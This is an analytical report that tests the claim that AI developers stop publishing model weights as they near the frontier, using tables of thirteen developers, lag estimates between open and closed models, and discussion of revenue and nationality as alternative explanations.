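| Developer | Distance from the frontier | What it restricted | Reason it gave | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In the lead with GPT-3 and GPT-4 | Weights, then research | Funding, model size and misuse, then mainly competition | gpt-oss in 2025, weaker than its flagship |
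| Google | At or near the front in 2021, caught off guard in 2023 | Weights, then research | Competition, for the research | Smaller models only |
| Stability AI | Behind by 2024 | Licence, and for a few months the weights of its largest models | Income for new models | Looser licence in July 2024, large model published that October |
| Mistral | Second in 2024, by its own ranking | Weights | Too few chips | Flagship under Apache 2.0 in December 2025 |
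| Meta | Five points behind in April 2026 | Weights and research | Safety, later "capabilities" too | Former flagship published in October 2026 |
| Alibaba | Fifth or seventh in spring 2026 | Weights | None | One flagship published in August 2026, the next one closed |
| DeepSeek | Two to ten months behind | Nothing | – | – |
| Z.ai | Level with the best open models in August 2026 | Timing of the weights | Safety | GLM-5.3 published after a short delay |
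| Moonshot AI | Best open-weight model in July 2026 | Licence, for large hosting companies | Commercial, by outside accounts | None |
| Anthropic | Behind in 2023, leading in December 2026 | Weights, from the start | Safety, for Mythos Preview | None |
| xAI | Level with the leaders in July 2025 | Weights of current models | Waits until newer versions are stable | Grok 2.5 in 2025, Grok 3 promised |
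| Thinking Machines | Behind | Nothing | – | – |
| Reflection | Behind | Weights not out by 17 October 2026 | – | – |

The three versions of the claim give different counts. Under the strict version, a developer can count both for and against the claim because it may have published one leading model and closed another.

| Version | Cases for | Cases against | No clear test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: developers at the frontier don't publish their flagships' weights | OpenAI, Google since 2021, Anthropic, xAI, Meta (Muse Wonder) | Google until 2019, Stability AI in 2022, Meta (Llama 3.1) | The other seven |
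| Trend: each developer publishes less as it catches up | OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, xAI | Google, Stability AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot | Alibaba, Anthropic, Thinking Machines, Reflection |
| One-way: closed flagships stay closed | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Stability AI, Mistral, Alibaba, Moonshot, and for older models Meta and xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Thinking Machines, Reflection |

### The strict version

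The strict version of this claim is false as a general rule, but it fits language models since mid-2024 well. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's general index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Llama 3.1 is the most recent counterexample. Meta's own claim that it matched the best closed models is weak evidence, but Epoch AI also rated it on par with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model of July 2024. Llama 3.1 scored about two points lower, within the margin of error. It stayed on par with the leading closed model for seven weeks, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

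Raschka ignores the margin of error and puts Llama 3.1 at 71 days behind. By the same rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. Someone who counts Llama 3.1 as a frontier model therefore has some reason to count K3.1 Pro too, and then the strict version would have failed again only a month ago. But two months is a bigger gap than it used to be, which is a reason not to count K3.1 Pro. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the previous period.

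### The trend version

DeepSeek is the clearest case against the claim that labs become less open as they near the frontier. When it published V3 in December 2024, the model was 9.8 months behind the first closed model with the same score, according to yaroslavvb. V4 Pro, in 2026, was only 2.2 months behind on the same index, and DeepSeek published it too. Z.ai narrowed its gap with the leader from nine points in July 2026 to about three by September, and it also published the better model.

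OpenAI's history supports the idea that developers become less open as they near the frontier. It published GPT-1, which Google's BERT soon beat, but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4, which was well ahead of every other model. Mistral, Meta and xAI were also more open when they were further behind.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Moonshot counts against the trend because it started with a closed model and now publishes its best ones, but it also tightened its licence as it caught up. Counting that as closing would change the result from five to four against the trend to five to four in favour. Alibaba changed course twice in 2026 at roughly the same distance from the frontier, so it doesn't belong on either side.

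### The one-way version

Nine of the thirteen developers have kept a flagship's weights closed at some point, and four of them later published the weights of a current flagship. Meta and xAI published the weights of older flagships. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published any flagship's weights since they first kept a flagship closed.

None of the four developers that resumed releasing weights was in the lead at the time. Mistral was far behind, Alibaba ranked fifth, and neither Moonshot's K2 nor Stability's image generator was the best of its day. Developers that close their weights may well release weights again, but none has yet done so with the best model in the world.

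### How far behind are open-weight models?

TIME reported on Epoch AI's estimate in late 2024, and Epoch AI published new estimates in October 2025 and May 2026. Mozilla reports the value of Epoch AI's index for September 2026. Raschka's December figure comes from a different index.

| Estimate | Lag | Gap in points | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | About a year | – | – |
| October 2025, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months | 7 | 1.1 to 5.3 months, 0 to 14 points |
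| May 2026, average since January | 4 months | 8 | 6 months under a stricter test, 7 to 11 points |
| 1 September 2026 | – | 5 | – |
| 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 31, on the other index | – |

Much of the eight- or nine-month drop in open models' estimated lag between late 2024 and October 2025 must come from the method, since the October average also covers 2023 and 2024. The 2024 report noted that Llama 3.1 took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. For the October figure, Epoch AI plotted the best closed and best open scores over time, then averaged the horizontal gap between the two lines across all score levels. It counted an open model as caught up if the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, caught up with GPT-4, which had 126, after about 14 months.

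The increase in Epoch AI's estimate of open models' lag, from 3.5 months in October to 4 months in May 2026, doesn't show that open models fell further behind. The increase is well within October's margin of error, and the May estimate averages over days instead of score levels.

Other researchers disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, divides most of them into steps of 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each step. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, and the gap had been growing since January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues, who chose different tests for each period, found that open models take about half as long to catch up each time. An update of DeepSeek's R1 matched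 OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. According to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, the gap was holding steady at about six months.

The private tests are more convincing because they are harder to train for. But researchers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their test questions secret, and some hosts may run the models badly, which would make the open models look worse than they are. A lag of three to ten months is defensible, depending on the test, and estimates for cybersecurity fall in the middle of that range.

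### A short lag doesn't mean that each developer stays open

The best open-weight model can come from a different company every few months, so a short lag behind closed models shows only that some capable developer was still releasing weights.

Suppose five equally good developers each have an independent 50 percent chance of publishing their next flagship's weights. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. On average, half of the flagships would be closed, but the lag of the best open model behind the frontier would hardly change.

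Developers aren't equally good, so one company's decision to withhold its weights can widen the gap between open and closed models. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, about six points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Muse Spark, which Meta had released 12 days earlier without weights, scored 155.1. If Meta had published the weights, the gap would have been less than three points.

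The lag is also counted from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had the model for months. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Llama 3.1 matched it about 16 months after that release, or about 23 months after GPT-4's training ended. The gap between the ends of the two models' training is shorter than 23 months, because Meta also needed time between training Llama 3.1 and releasing it. The published lag is therefore too short only if closed developers hold their models back for longer than open ones do. They probably do, since OpenAI and Anthropic seem to spend more time on safety tests than Moonshot and Z.ai. If Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, the public waited another 114 days for Fable 5.

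Llama 3.1 is also a weaker counterexample to the strict version if unreleased models count. OpenAI was presumably already working on its first reasoning models when Llama 3.1 came out, so the flagship Meta published may have matched its rivals' products but not the models they were still developing.

### Why the count is weak evidence

Nine clear cases is a small sample. If each developer had tossed a coin to decide, at least six of the nine would still fit the trend version about a quarter of the time. The decisions also weren't independent, since Mistral and Meta both returned to open models partly in response to Chinese developers.

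People also tend to study companies because they closed, which makes closing look more common than it is. Of the five best-known precedents (OpenAI, Google, Stability AI, Mistral and Meta), three support the trend version and two count against it. Of the other developers with a clear result, one supports it and three count against it. This list of thirteen isn't a random sample either, since it leaves out companies that never got close enough to the frontier for anyone to ask what they would do with a leading model.

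A developer's distance from the frontier can change without any decision on its part. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the skills that matter most in tests change every 12 to 18 months. At the end of 2024, a few months after Llama 3.1 matched the best models, the leading downloadable model trailed OpenAI's o1 by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (Epoch AI). A company that plans its policy a year ahead can't know whether it will be near the frontier at release.

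Several other things usually changed at the same time. OpenAI had a new investor and a much larger model when it closed GPT-3, and Meta had new AI leadership and much higher spending when it closed Muse Spark. Björkegren mentions that some industry observers noticed early on that secrecy arrived with economically useful models. With so few companies, no statistical method could separate these causes.

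Closing may also move a company towards the frontier, because revenue from selling exclusive access pays for the next model. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025. If closing has this effect, companies that gave their models away would be further behind partly because they did so, and the same pattern would appear even if no developer changed its policy on catching up.

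### Distance or income?

In the most useful comparisons, a developer's income changed but its distance from the frontier didn't, or the reverse. Google was near the frontier both when it published T5 and when it withheld LaMDA, which was closer to a product. DeepSeek got much closer to the frontier between V3 and V4 Pro, but it still sold cheap access to models that anyone could download. Both cases suggest that money affects openness more than distance from the frontier does.

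Source of income also separates the other open developers from the closed ones somewhat better. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their own models and keep them closed, while Mistral and Meta changed their policies roughly when their sources of income changed. Thinking Machines sells a service for fine-tuning open models, so publishing Inkling brings it customers. Amazon, which earns most of its AI income by renting out computers, published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo immediately became the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the frontier according to Raschka.

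Several cases fit this explanation poorly. Moonshot and Z.ai also depend on selling their models for income, yet they publish them. Google has plenty of other income and has kept its flagships closed for five years. Alibaba made opposite decisions within months, with the same cloud business behind it. Adding other causes, such as Moonshot's shortage of chips, can account for most of these cases. But an explanation that people can adjust this freely will usually fit outcomes they already know, so its advantage over distance from the frontier is smaller than it looks.

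Distance from the frontier better explains openness among the leading developers. Google and Meta could both afford to give their best models away, but since Llama 3.1 neither has released the weights of a model that matched the leaders. The leader has the most revenue to lose and would add the most risk by releasing its weights, so keeping them closed is attractive even to a company with other income. Among developers further behind, openness seems to depend on their other income, chip supply and competitors.

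Nationality complicates even this conclusion. Every developer that has led in language models since 2020 is American or, like Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Nearly all the developers that come close and still publish their weights are Chinese, so their openness may have more to do with their position as Chinese companies than with their rank. Moonshot has come second and published its weights, but no Chinese developer has yet been first.
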